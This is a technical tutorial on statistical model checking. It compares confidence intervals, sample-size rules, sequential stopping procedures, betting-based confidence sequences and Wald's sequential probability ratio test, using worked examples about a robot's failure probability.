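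Some of those unlucky values for the Wilson interval are very close to 0 and 1, where designers want a safe system's probability of failure or success to be. Suppose a robot's true failure probability is 0.000176. A 95% Wilson interval computed from 1,000 runs contains that value only 84% of the time. A single failure raises the interval's lower end to 0.0001766, just above the true value, and about 16% of such samples contain at least one failure.

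The Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which adjusts for x being a whole number, comes much closer to the nominal coverage. Meggendorfer and colleagues presented it as sound. Budde and colleagues, who include the same three authors, later classified it as unsound because its coverage can fall slightly below the confidence level when that level is high and p is near 0 or 1.

Recent papers differ in which interval they use. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), on keeping agents safe when their sensors misclassify their surroundings, uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, even though they are wider, because a later theorem needs guaranteed coverage. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing AI agents, proves its guarantee for the Clopper-Pearson interval but uses the Wilson interval in practice, on the grounds that its coverage is similar. The proof therefore does not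 apply to the intervals that users get.

### Four failures in 1,000 runs

For the retrained robot, with 996 successes in 1,000 runs, the five methods give these 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval for p | Contains 0.99? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 0.9921 to 0.9999 | no | no |
| Wilson | 0.9898 to 0.9984 | yes | no |
| Agresti-Coull | 0.9894 to 0.9988 | yes | no |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.9898 to 0.9989 | yes | yes |
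| Okamoto | 0.9531 to 1 | yes | yes |

A team that used the normal interval would conclude that the robot meets its requirement. The standard error is √(0.996 × 0.004/1000), or about 0.0020, so the interval extends 0.0039 either way and its lower end is above 0.99. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.9898, so that interval does not establish whether the robot meets the requirement. The Okamoto half-width is √(ln(40)/2000), or about 0.043, more than four times the failure rate the designers will accept.

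If the designers care only about how low p could be, they can assign all of δ to the lower limit, which becomes B(0.05; 996, 5), or about 0.9909. This is above 0.99, so the same data now support the requirement at 95% confidence. The calculation is valid if the designers chose it before seeing the results. If they compute the two-sided interval first and switch when its lower limit is too low, they allow a 2.5% chance of error at the upper limit and 5% at the lower, or 7.5% in all.

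### When no run fails

With a perfect record, the one-sided calculation needs only a logarithm. Let q be the largest failure probability that the designers would tolerate. If the true failure probability is q or more, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out such a system with confidence 1 − δ, the designers need (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q)

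For q = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the required number of runs, n, is 2,995. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so n is close to ln(1/δ)/q. At 95% confidence this is about 3/q, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses this rule to check whether randomly drawn models of a physical system are stable, and gets about 3,000 samples for q = 0.001.

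The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/q. The last column below shows how long a physical robot would have to drive if every run took the full 20 seconds.

| Failure probability at most | Runs without failure, 95% confidence | Runs without failure, 99% confidence | Driving time at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 17 hours |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7 days |
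| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 69 days |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1.9 years |

The Okamoto bound requires far too many runs for this task. Its one-sided form needs ln(1/δ)/(2q²) runs. Because q is squared, a limit of 0.001 would take almost 1.5 million successful runs instead of 2,995.

The robot's requirement corresponds to q = 0.01, so 299 successes in a row would be enough. But a robot can meet the requirement and still fail this test. It would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time with p = 0.995, and 74% of the time with p = 0.999. If a run fails, the designers cannot discard the batch and keep running new batches of 299 until one has no failures, because a robot that doesn't meet the requirement would eventually pass too.

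They can decide in advance to allow some failures, but the test then needs more runs. Allowing one failure requires 473 runs, and allowing four requires 913. With the 913-run test, the robot with p = 0.995 has a 52% chance of passing, while a robot with p = 0.99 or less still has at most a 5% chance.

Showing that failures are rare takes far fewer runs than measuring how rare they are. To estimate a failure probability of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, a user would need to see nearly 400 failures, which takes about 384,000 runs. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs when the user controls the simulator.

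### Average costs

Some requirements concern an average instead of a probability. The designers might want to know the robot's mean travel time, its mean energy use or the mean number of times it brakes hard. Researchers call these quantities rewards, even when lower values are better. Nimal (2010), in *Statistical Approaches for Probabilistic Model Checking*, added sampling methods for estimating rewards to PRISM and believed nobody had done so before.

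If the cost of a run always lies between two known numbers a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval. The half-width is

ε = (b − a) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The Okamoto bound is the special case in which a = 0 and b = 1. For travel time, the designers can count a failed run as 20 seconds, so a = 0 and b = 20. A thousand runs then give the mean to within 0.86 seconds at 95% confidence, and getting within 0.1 seconds takes 73,778 runs.

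The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) gets more out of the same data. Let F(t) be the probability that a run costs at most t, and let F̂(t) be the share of sampled runs that did. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

at every t simultaneously. For 1,000 runs, Δ is about 0.043. The lowest mean that fits inside this band comes from taking the most expensive 4.3% of the runs and changing their cost to a. The highest comes from taking the cheapest 4.3% and changing their cost to b.

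Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,000 runs took exactly 12 seconds. Moving 4.3% of them to 0 gives a lower limit of 11.48 seconds, and moving 4.3% to 20 gives an upper limit of 12.34. Hoeffding's interval runs from 11.14 to 12.86, which is twice as wide. Budde and colleagues prove that the DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is never less than half its width. On 44 test cases with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the DKW intervals.

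### Costs without an upper limit

Both methods require a known b. Without it, no method can give a finite upper limit on the mean that is sound for every system. Suppose each run has a value of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 1. A sample of 500 runs misses the large value about 61% of the time. The normal interval is then the single point 0, and Budde and colleagues measured its coverage in this example at about 0.39 instead of 0.95.

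More runs would solve the problem in this example, but not in general. After any number of runs, there could still be an outcome that is too rare to have appeared but whose loss is large enough to dominate the mean. An outcome with probability τ and loss v/τ adds v to the mean, and v can be arbitrarily large.

Quantities with no upper limit also occur in ordinary models. One of Nimal's examples simulates a six-sided die by tossing a coin. The procedure needs 3.67 tosses on average, but some outcomes send it back to an earlier step, so there is no maximum number of tosses. The robot's travel time would also have no maximum if its 20-second limit were removed.

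Budde and colleagues show that, for a finite Markov chain, limits on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest cost per state can in theory bound the effect of very long runs. But the resulting numbers are far too large to use. For a chain with five states and a smallest transition probability of 0.05, the method would have to allow for runs of more than 5 × 10⁸ steps.

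A lower limit on the mean cost is still available because costs cannot be negative. The user sets the highest fraction Δ of the sampled runs' costs to zero, then takes the mean over all runs. This limit is sound for any n and approaches the true mean as n grows. In the 44 test cases, using ten times as many runs reduced the remaining gap by a factor of 2.6 on average.

Quantiles, such as the median, can be bounded above and below even when the measured quantity has no maximum, because a very rare outcome barely moves them, however large it is. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model of someone who collects 15 different coupons, drawing four at a time. From 100 runs, DKW gave only a lower bound, 10.08, on the mean number of draws. For the 0.3-quantile, the smallest number of draws that is enough in at least 30% of runs,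 it gave an interval from 9 to 11.

### What happens on real models

The failures of the normal interval described so far come from examples chosen to expose them. In their earlier paper on sound methods, Budde and colleagues tested whether the interval also fails on ordinary benchmark models. They took 44 combinations of a model, its settings and an average-cost property, including communication protocols, leader elections and the coupon collector. If a property had no limit on the number of steps, they added one so that Hoeffding and DKW could apply, and made it large enough to leave the first three digits of the answer unchanged.

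For each combination, they computed a 95% interval from 1,000 runs, repeated this 5,000 times, and counted how often the interval contained the reference value. They then computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the measured coverage to distinguish real shortfalls from chance variation. Student's t, the other textbook method in the comparison, is a variant of the normal interval meant for small samples.

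| Method | Cases with coverage below 0.95 | Cases where chance is an unlikely explanation | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 10 | 0.908 | 0.946 |
| Student's t | 32 | 9 | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DKW | 0 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On average, the two textbook methods are correct in very close to the intended 95% of repetitions. In the worst cases, they are wrong in 9% to 10% of repetitions, about twice as often as they should be, and users cannot tell from their own results whether their model is one of those cases.

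The sound methods were almost never wrong, but some of their intervals were too wide to be useful. For one wireless-network model with a mean cost of 13,469, the normal interval had a half-width of 184 but fell short of its nominal coverage. The DKW interval had a half-width of 655,911, and Hoeffding's was twice that. Most of this width comes from b, which the tool calculated by assuming that every step could incur the largest cost of any state. A modeller who can prove a smaller maximum gets a narrower interval from the same runs. The robot's 20-second limit already provides a small maximum, so the DKW half-width for its mean travel time is at most 0.86 seconds after 1,000 runs.

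## Stopping early when estimating a probability

A user who fixes n in advance needs 9,701 runs for a 95% interval with a half-width of 0.01, because the robot might fail half the time, which is when the interval is widest. If the robot never fails, the Clopper-Pearson interval is narrow enough after 183 runs, extending from 0.980 to 1. On a physical robot with 20-second runs, 183 runs take about an hour and 9,701 take 54 hours.

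An ordinary confidence interval loses its coverage guarantee if we compute it after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, because the number of runs then depends on the results.

### How repeated looks break the guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee applies to a single interval, computed after a number of runs that the user chose beforehand. Budde and colleagues point out that the estimate and the width of the interval are generally correlated. If a robot succeeds unusually often in its first runs, the estimate is high and the interval is narrow, so a procedure that stops once the interval is narrow enough tends to stop when the estimate is too high.

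Suppose the robot's true p is 0.979. The table shows the three earliest points at which the procedure can stop.

| Failures so far | Procedure stops after | Interval for p | Probability of stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 runs | 0.9800 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 276 runs | 0.9800 to 0.9999 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 347 runs | 0.9793 to 0.9993 | 1.0% |

All three intervals lie above the true value. If the user had fixed n at 183, the lower limit would be too high 2.1% of the time, which is within the 2.5% that the method allows. Under the stopping rule, a robot that fails early has more chances to produce a misleading interval, so the lower limit is too high 4.2% of the time, not counting errors at the upper limit.

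The loss of coverage is often small. Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, measured a coverage of 0.94 for this procedure at p = 0.02, but their 200 repetitions are too few to distinguish 0.94 from 0.95. The model checker UPPAAL applies the Clopper-Pearson method in this way when the user does not specify a number of runs, according to its documentation page *Confidence Intervals*.

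Other stopping rules can do much more harm. An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the random fluctuations of x/n occasionally exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n if sampling continues long enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* uses this to show that someone with unlimited runs will eventually get an interval that excludes the true value if they wait for one.

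### The Chow-Robbins procedure

In 1965 Chow and Robbins studied the same kind of rule with the normal interval, where the user recomputes the interval after every run and stops once its half-width is at most ε. They proved that the coverage approaches 1 − δ as ε approaches zero. A very small ε requires so many runs that the estimated variance becomes accurate, and chance then has little effect on when the user stops. The theorem doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for a particular ε.

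The normal interval has zero width as long as every run succeeds. If a reliable robot succeeds on its first run, the simplest version of the procedure would therefore stop and report that p is exactly 1.

Budde and colleagues included the Chow-Robbins procedure in their experiment on 44 average-cost cases, at a nominal coverage of 0.95. The average coverage was 0.937, and in 16 cases the shortfall was unlikely to be due to chance. In the worst case, coverage was 0.723, so the interval missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. With a fixed 1,000 runs, the coverage of the same normal interval never fell below 0.908.

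The figure of 0.723 concerns average costs, which can take rare large values, so it does not carry over directly to a success probability. For probabilities, Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of 90% intervals with a half-width of 0.05, and found that it fell below 0.9 for some values of p with both Chow-Robbins and repeated Clopper-Pearson. The sound alternative for average costs, choosing n in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, took more than ten minutes in 39 of the 44 cases.

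### Choosing n after a pilot

The simplest valid remedy is to calculate n for the worst case, p = 0.5, and complete all the runs. A two-step scheme can often reduce that number by first finding out roughly where p is:

1. Split the permitted error δ into two parts, δ₁ and δ₂.
2. Carry out a pilot batch of fixed size and compute a rough interval for p with confidence 1 − δ₁.
3. Take the value in the rough interval that is nearest to 0.5, and calculate how many runs an estimate would need if p had that value and the permitted error were δ₂.
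4. Carry out that many new runs and report x/n ± ε.

Jegourel and colleagues use the Massart bound for the third step. If q is the smaller of p and 1 − p, it requires

n ≥ 2(q + ε/3)(1 − q − ε/3) · ln(2/δ₂) / ε²

The Okamoto bound has the same form, but with the worst-case variance of 1/4 in place of the two bracketed terms.

Suppose the robot fails twice in a pilot of 500 runs, and the designers choose δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.04. The rough interval extends down to 0.9816, so q is 0.0184 and the second batch needs about 1,665 runs. The results of the second batch do not affect its size. The total is about 2,165 runs, less than a quarter of 9,701. The result can be wrong only if the rough interval does not contain p or the second estimate is off by more than ε, so the chance of error is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

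*Clopper-Pearson Algorithms for Efficient Statistical Model Checking Estimation* (Bu and Sun, 2024) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval in the third step instead, according to Budde and colleagues.

The algorithm that Jegourel and colleagues published differs from this scheme because it recomputes the rough interval after every run, so δ₁ no longer limits the chance that one of those intervals misses p. They also report 3,283 runs for p = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, but their formula gives 3,725.

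*On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, Sun and Dong, 2018) tested different ways to split δ = 0.05 and found that the best split depends on p. At p = 0.02, the algorithm needed the fewest runs when δ₁ was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At p = 0.25, the best range was 0.01 to 0.015. The paper advises keeping δ₁ closer to zero than to δ. The Okamoto bound caps the number of runs, and in the paper's tests the number rose towards this cap faster as δ₁ approached δ than as it approached zero.

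### Making each look stricter

Frey's 2010 method lets the user check the interval after every run but computes each interval at a stricter confidence level, 1 − δ*. The user calculates δ* before sampling starts. This calculation involves counting, for every point at which the procedure could stop, the sequences of successes and failures that lead there without stopping earlier. In the table above, 183 sequences lead to a stop after 276 runs with one failure, because the failure has to occur within the first 183 runs. There are 33,672 sequences that lead to a stop after 347 runs with two failures.

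These counts give the exact coverage for any p. The user then lowers δ* until coverage is at least 1 − δ for every p. The method is sound, but Jegourel and colleagues could not get results for any ε below 0.1, partly because the counts exceeded 10³⁰⁹ and their software could not store them.

A cruder remedy is to check the results only after a few numbers of runs chosen in advance and divide δ among these checks. With δ = 0.05 and checks after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 runs, each interval can have an error probability of at most 0.01, so the chance that any of the five is wrong is at most 0.05. If the number of checks has no limit, check number i can get 6δ/(π²i²), because these shares add up to δ.

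*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* proves that if the results are checked at evenly spaced intervals and the permitted error probability halves at each check, the guaranteed width of the confidence interval never shrinks to zero, because the stricter confidence level cancels out the benefit of the extra runs.

### Betting against a value of p

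A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the success probability p, however long sampling goes on. The user can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value c for p.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each run, the gambler uses the earlier results to predict a success probability u. If the run succeeds, the wealth is multiplied by u/c, and if it fails, by (1 − u)/(1 − c). Suppose c is the true success probability. The average multiplier is then

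c · u/c + (1 − c) · (1 − u)/(1 − c) = u + (1 − u) = 1

If c is correct, no choice of u can make the wealth grow on average, which is why *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (Durand and Wintenberger, 2025) describes such a process as a fair game. If c is wrong and the predictions approach the true p, the wealth eventually grows.

By Ville's inequality (1939), if c is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To see why, let δ = 0.05 and suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. The game is fair, so the average wealth is still 1. If the gambler reached 20 with a probability of more than 1/20, those cases alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible.

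To get an interval, the user runs one such game for every candidate c, all on the same results, and discards a candidate when its game reaches 20. The remaining candidates form the interval. The true p is one of the original candidates, and the user has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding it. In practice, a program only has to find the interval's two ends.

A simple prediction rule is u = (successes so far + 1)/(runs so far + 2), which starts at 1/2. The product of all the multipliers then reduces to a short formula:

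wealth = 1 / ((n + 1) · P(x successes in n runs if p = c))

If c = 0.9 and the robot never fails, the wealth falls to 0.56 after one run and 0.26 after nine, because the early predictions are too low. It then rises to 0.76 after 30 runs, 3.8 after 50, and 20.5 after 69, when the user discards 0.9.

### What the freedom to stop costs

For the retrained robot, with 996 successes in 1,000 runs, this rule gives an interval from 0.9818 to 0.9998. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data is 0.9898 to 0.9989, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the width. The ratio of the widths grows slowly with the number of runs. For a system that succeeds half the time, it is about 1.8 after 1,000 runs and 2.2 after a million.

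A confidence sequence is unavoidably somewhat wider than an ordinary interval. An ordinary interval shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n). According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, the best possible rate for a confidence sequence is √((ln ln n + ln(1/δ))/n). The additional ln ln n term is small, reaching only 2.6 after a million runs.

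A wider interval can still save runs if it lets the user stop early. The next table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% interval with a total width of 0.02. The last row uses the prediction rule u = (successes so far + 99)/(runs so far + 100), which starts at 0.99.

| Method | Runs if none fail | Runs if half fail | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, n fixed in advance | 9,701 | 9,701 | yes |
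| Clopper-Pearson after every run | 183 | about 9,700 | no |
| Two steps with Massart bound, 500-run pilot | about 1,570 | about 20,000 | yes |
| Betting, first prediction 0.5 | 451 | about 40,000 | yes |
| Betting, first prediction 0.99 | 204 | about 360,000 | yes |

For a robot that never fails, a good first prediction brings the sound method within 21 runs of the unsound one. If the designers' prediction is badly wrong, the sound method needs many more runs, but its coverage guarantee still holds. The designers must choose the rule before sampling starts.

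The predictions can also come from outside the data. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to set the bets for tests on a physical robot. The multiplier is 1 + λ(y − c), where y is the result of the run and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. This form works for any score between 0 and 1, so it can also estimate an average score. Chen and Weng prove that the coverage holds even if the simulators are poor, though inaccurate bets make the interval wider. The note gives synthetic examples but no measurements from physical robots.

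### Stopping at a relative error

A half-width of 0.01 is too large for measuring a failure probability of 0.001. The user may instead want an estimate within a fraction r (such as 10%) of the true probability p. No number of runs fixed in advance is enough for every p, because rarer failures take more runs to appear.

Watanabe's rule fixes the number of failures instead. The user keeps sampling until the number of failures exceeds

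3(1 + r)/r² · ln(2/δ)

For r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 1,218 failures, or about 1.2 million runs if the failure probability is 0.001. This is about three times the 384,000 runs that would be enough if the user already knew roughly how rare failures were.

An older algorithm by Dagum and colleagues roughly estimates the mean, then the spread, and uses both to set the size of the final batch. It works for any quantity between 0 and 1, but this generality makes it slower for yes-or-no results. In tests by Jegourel and colleagues with a true probability of 0.001, r = 0.1 and 99% confidence, it needed 8.1 million runs on average, compared with 1.7 million for Watanabe's rule.

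Watanabe's rule would never stop for a robot that never fails. Jegourel and colleagues avoid this in their own relative-error algorithm by having the user choose the smallest probability worth measuring, which limits the number of runs. If the final estimate is below that minimum, the user reports only that the failure probability is smaller than the minimum.

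## Testing whether a probability meets a threshold

The robot's designers may only need to decide whether p reaches 0.99, which can take far fewer runs than estimating p. If a badly trained robot fails in five of its first ten runs, the designers can stop and conclude that p is below 0.99, because five or more failures in ten runs would have a probability of about one in 40 million if p were 0.99. Estimating the same robot's p to within 0.01 would take thousands of runs.

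The saving shrinks as p approaches the threshold. Distinguishing a robot with p = 0.9901 from one with p = 0.9899, with a 1% chance of error either way, takes more than five million runs. No number of runs can show that p is exactly 0.99, because some slightly different value would always fit the results too.

### The indifference region

Wald's solution is to leave a gap around the threshold. The user chooses a distance d and tests two hypotheses:

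- p is at least θ + d
- p is at most θ − d

The band between them is the indifference region. If p lies inside it, the user accepts either verdict, and the error limits do not apply. If p lies outside it, the probability of a wrong rejection must be at most α, and the probability of a wrong acceptance at most β. For the robot, let d = 0.005 and α = β = 0.01. The test then has to distinguish robots with p of 0.995 or more from robots with p of 0.985 or less.

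An acceptance is therefore evidence against p ≤ 0.985, not against p < 0.99. Designers who cannot tolerate a probability of 0.987 can put the whole region above the threshold and test 0.995 against 0.99. This takes more runs because the two values are closer together.

### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). After every run, the user asks how much more probable the results so far would be if p were θ + d than if p were θ − d. After x successes and m failures, the likelihood ratio is

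R = (θ + d)ˣ (1 − θ − d)ᵐ / [(θ − d)ˣ (1 − θ + d)ᵐ]

A large R favours the better system and a small R the worse one. It is easier to work with the logarithm of R, because each run then adds a fixed amount to a running score:

- A success adds ln((θ + d)/(θ − d)), which is positive.
- A failure adds ln((1 − θ − d)/(1 − θ + d)), which is negative.

The score starts at 0. The test accepts when the score reaches an upper limit, rejects when it reaches a lower limit, and otherwise continues. The formula uses only the two edges of the indifference region, because a system further from the threshold is easier to judge.

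To choose the upper limit, consider every sequence of results that ends in acceptance at a ratio of at least U. Each of these sequences is at least U times as probable under θ + d as under θ − d. Their total probability under θ + d cannot exceed 1, so their total probability under θ − d cannot exceed 1/U. That total is the chance of wrongly accepting a system at θ − d. Setting U = 1/β keeps it at or below β, and the mirror-image argument gives a lower limit of α for the ratio. These are the strict limits:

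accept when ln R ≥ ln(1/β), reject when ln R ≤ ln α

Wald's usual limits are slightly closer together:

accept when ln R ≥ ln((1 − α)/β), reject when ln R ≤ ln(α/(1 − β))

They come from the same argument with two approximations. The first sets the total probability of acceptance under θ + d to 1 − α instead of 1, and the second treats the ratio as landing exactly on the limit when the test stops. The last run usually carries the ratio past the limit, which statisticians call overshoot.

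Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that the usual limits do not guarantee that the errors stay below α and β, although Reijsbergen and colleagues present them as a guarantee. Any excess is small, because the chance of wrong acceptance is at most β/(1 − α) and the chance of wrong rejection is at most α/(1 − β). The two chances add up to at most α + β, so at most one can be above its target. Fischer and Ramdas modify the ratio so that it does not overshoot. Their version guarantees both error rates, and in their simulations it needed fewer runs than the usual test. The usual limits remain common in model checking, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), which checks properties that compare several runs, still gives them as the traditional choice.

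### The robot's test

With θ = 0.99 and d = 0.005, the two steps are

success: ln(0.995/0.985) = +0.0101

failure: ln(0.005/0.015) = −1.0986

The usual limits for α = β = 0.01 are ln 99 and −ln 99, or ±4.595. If no run fails, the score reaches the upper limit after 4.595/0.010101 = 454.9 runs, so the test accepts after 455. Each failure lowers the score by as much as 108.8 successes raise it, so every failure adds about 109 successes to the number required. The strict limits of ±4.605 give a full guarantee and, for this robot, require 456 runs instead of 455 when none fails.

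Rejection takes at least five failures, because four lower the score by only 4.394. The test rejects if the fifth failure comes within the first 93 runs. If it comes later, the successes have raised the score enough for the test to continue, and the test then rejects if a sixth failure comes by run 203.

The retrained robot, which failed in 4 of 1,000 runs, would have passed this test within 894 runs. Its two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval included the threshold of 0.99, so the interval did not settle whether the robot met it. The results are consistent because the test only compares 0.995 with 0.985 and does not need to exclude 0.99.

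The expected length of a test is the average final score divided by the average change per run. At p = 0.995, a run raises the score by 0.995 × 0.010101 − 0.005 × 1.0986 = 0.00456 on average. The test ends near +4.595 in 99% of cases and near −4.595 in 1%, so the average final score is 4.503. The expected length is therefore 4.503/0.00456, or about 990 runs.

This calculation leaves out overshoot. Overshoot makes little difference at the upper limit, because each success adds only 0.01. At the lower limit, the final failure takes the score past the limit by about 0.4 on average, so rejections take longer than the simple formula predicts. The table gives approximate values with and without a correction for overshoot.

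| True p | Expected runs, ignoring overshoot | Expected runs, with overshoot | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | 455 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 510 | 510 | over 99.9% |
| 0.995 | 990 | 990 | 99.3% |
| 0.991 | 1,900 | 2,060 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 1,750 | 1,910 | 32% |
| 0.985 | 690 | 750 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 110 | under 0.1% |

The test takes longest at about p = 0.991, where the effects of successes and failures on the score cancel out on average. The simple formula would divide zero by zero there, so the table's figure of 1,900 runs comes from dividing the squared limit (21.1) by the average squared step (0.0111).

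The test rejects a robot that exactly meets the requirement, with p = 0.99, about two times out of three. This is allowed because 0.99 is in the middle of the indifference region, but designers told only that the test has "1% error" might not expect it.

The SPRT has no maximum length. On a physical robot, 990 runs of up to 20 seconds take at most five and a half hours, but the test may need more runs than a team with only one day in the laboratory can complete. With the strict limits, the team can stop at any time, planned or not, and report that the test reached no verdict. Stopping early cannot raise the chance of a wrong verdict, because the bound already covers every moment at which the score could cross a limit.

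### The same decision from a fixed number of runs

A single sampling plan fixes both the number of runs n and the largest number of failures c that still counts as a pass. The idea comes from factory inspection, where an inspector draws one batch of items and accepts or rejects the whole delivery. The designers look for the smallest n for which some c meets two conditions:

- A robot with p = 0.995 has more than c failures with probability at most α.
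- A robot with p = 0.985 has c failures or fewer with probability at most β.

For α = β = 0.01, the binomial distribution gives n = 2,033 and c = 18. The SPRT is expected to take about half as many runs at p = 0.995 and just over a third as many at p = 0.985. Near p = 0.991, the two tests need about the same number on average. Some designers may prefer the fixed plan because they can book the laboratory in advance and run all the simulations in parallel.

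Reijsbergen and colleagues analyse a simpler version, which accepts if the observed success rate is at least θ and calculates n from the normal distribution. For the robot, n is 3,199. This version needs more runs because it puts the cutoff at exactly 0.99. The number of failures varies more for the worse robot than for the better one, so the better cutoff is slightly closer to 0.995 than 0.99 is. The cutoff of 18 failures in 2,033 runs corresponds to a success rate of 0.9911.

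### What suffers near the threshold

Every test has some weakness when p is very close to θ. Reijsbergen and colleagues sort tests into three classes by that weakness.

**Correctness.** The SPRT and single sampling plans always reach a verdict eventually, and usually soon. If p is inside the indifference region, the probability of a wrong verdict may be well above α or β. Budde and colleagues count the SPRT as sound because they treat this region like the half-width ε of an interval, since both specify how much error the user has agreed to accept.

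A test based on a confidence interval returns "unknown" if the interval contains the threshold θ. Budde and colleagues note that such a test is sound if the interval is sound. The limit on wrong verdicts then holds however close the true probability p is to θ, but if p is very close, the test will usually return "unknown".

The test can make only one kind of error on a given robot, wrong acceptance if p is below 0.99 and wrong rejection if p is above it. Each end of the interval can therefore have the full error α, so a 98% interval gives a test with a 1% error limit. The user also needs to choose a distance ζ (zeta) so that the test nearly always reaches a verdict when p is more than ζ from the threshold. With ζ = 0.005 and a 1% limit on the probability of reaching no verdict, the normal approximation that Reijsbergen and colleagues use gives 10,578 runs for the robot, while the Okamoto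 bound gives 368,414.

Some sequential tests run for as long as necessary to keep the error below α for every p other than θ, and they always reach a verdict eventually. *A sequential hypothesis test based on a generalized Azuma inequality* (Reijsbergen, Scheinhardt and de Boer, 2015) introduced one, now called the Azuma test. The other such test in the comparison is the Darling-Robbins test, based on a result from 1968.

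Both follow the surplus x − nθ, the number of successes beyond what the threshold predicts, and stop when it leaves a band around zero that widens with n. The band has to widen faster than √n, or random fluctuations would eventually carry the surplus out of it even when p = θ. It also has to widen more slowly than n. The surplus grows in proportion to n when p differs from θ, and it might never catch up with a band that widened just as fast. The two tests use these curves:

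Azuma: a(n + k)^(3/4)

Darling-Robbins: √(a(n + 1) ln(n + k))

The constants a and k set the error limit, which for the Azuma test is e^(−2a²√k). Many pairs give the same limit, so the user guesses the distance between p and θ and chooses the pair that makes the test fastest at that distance. A bad guess makes the test slower but not less reliable.

Like the Okamoto bound, the Azuma curve does not account for the small variance near p = 1. For the robot with p = 0.995 and a 1% error limit, the formula implies about 240,000 runs even with a perfect guess. If the user stops when the interval excludes 0.99, a betting confidence sequence gives the same kind of guarantee and would take roughly 7,000 runs with a first prediction of 0.5.

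The comparison excludes two other designs. Bayesian tests add a prior distribution over p, and a test that Lai proposed in 1988 weighs a penalty for each run against a penalty for a wrong verdict and minimises the expected total.

### Measured run counts

Reijsbergen and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times on simulated yes-or-no results with a known p, using α = β = 0.05. The next table gives the average number of runs for a threshold of 0.5. In each column, the user's parameter (d, ζ or the guess) equals the true distance from the threshold, which is the case the tests were set up for.

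| Test | What suffers near θ | Runs at p = 0.6 | Runs at p = 0.501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | correctness | 37 | 312,000 |
| Single sampling plan | correctness | 64 | 676,000 |
| Normal interval, n fixed | chance of a verdict | 258 | 2.63 million |
| Chow-Robbins interval | chance of a verdict | 247 | 2.63 million |
| Okamoto interval | chance of a verdict | 600 | 5.99 million |
| Azuma | running time | 380 | 3.78 million |
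| Darling-Robbins | running time | 1,170 | 21.8 million |

The normal interval takes four times as many runs as the single sampling plan because it has to distinguish probabilities that are half as far apart. With a parameter of 0.1, the sampling plan distinguishes p = 0.6 from p = 0.4, while the interval has to distinguish 0.6 from 0.5, and the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the distance. The SPRT reduces the number of runs further, from 64 to 37, by stopping early.

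At a threshold of 0.2 and a true p of 0.21, the SPRT took 2,140 runs, the normal interval took 17,100 and the Okamoto interval took 59,900. The gap in runs between the two intervals is wider than at a threshold of 0.5, and it would be wider still at the thresholds close to 1 found in safety requirements.

### When the user misjudges the distance

Nobody knows in advance how far p is from the threshold. The classes differ most when p is much closer to it than the user assumed. In the next table, the parameter is still 0.1, but p is 0.501.

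| Test | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 48% | 52% | 0% | 68 |
| Single sampling plan | 48% | 52% | 0% | 64 |
| Normal interval, n fixed | 5.5% | 4.7% | 90% | 259 |
| Okamoto interval | 0.6% | 0.9% | 98.5% | 600 |
| Azuma | 0% | 0% | 100% | stopped after 60 seconds |
| Darling-Robbins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27 million |

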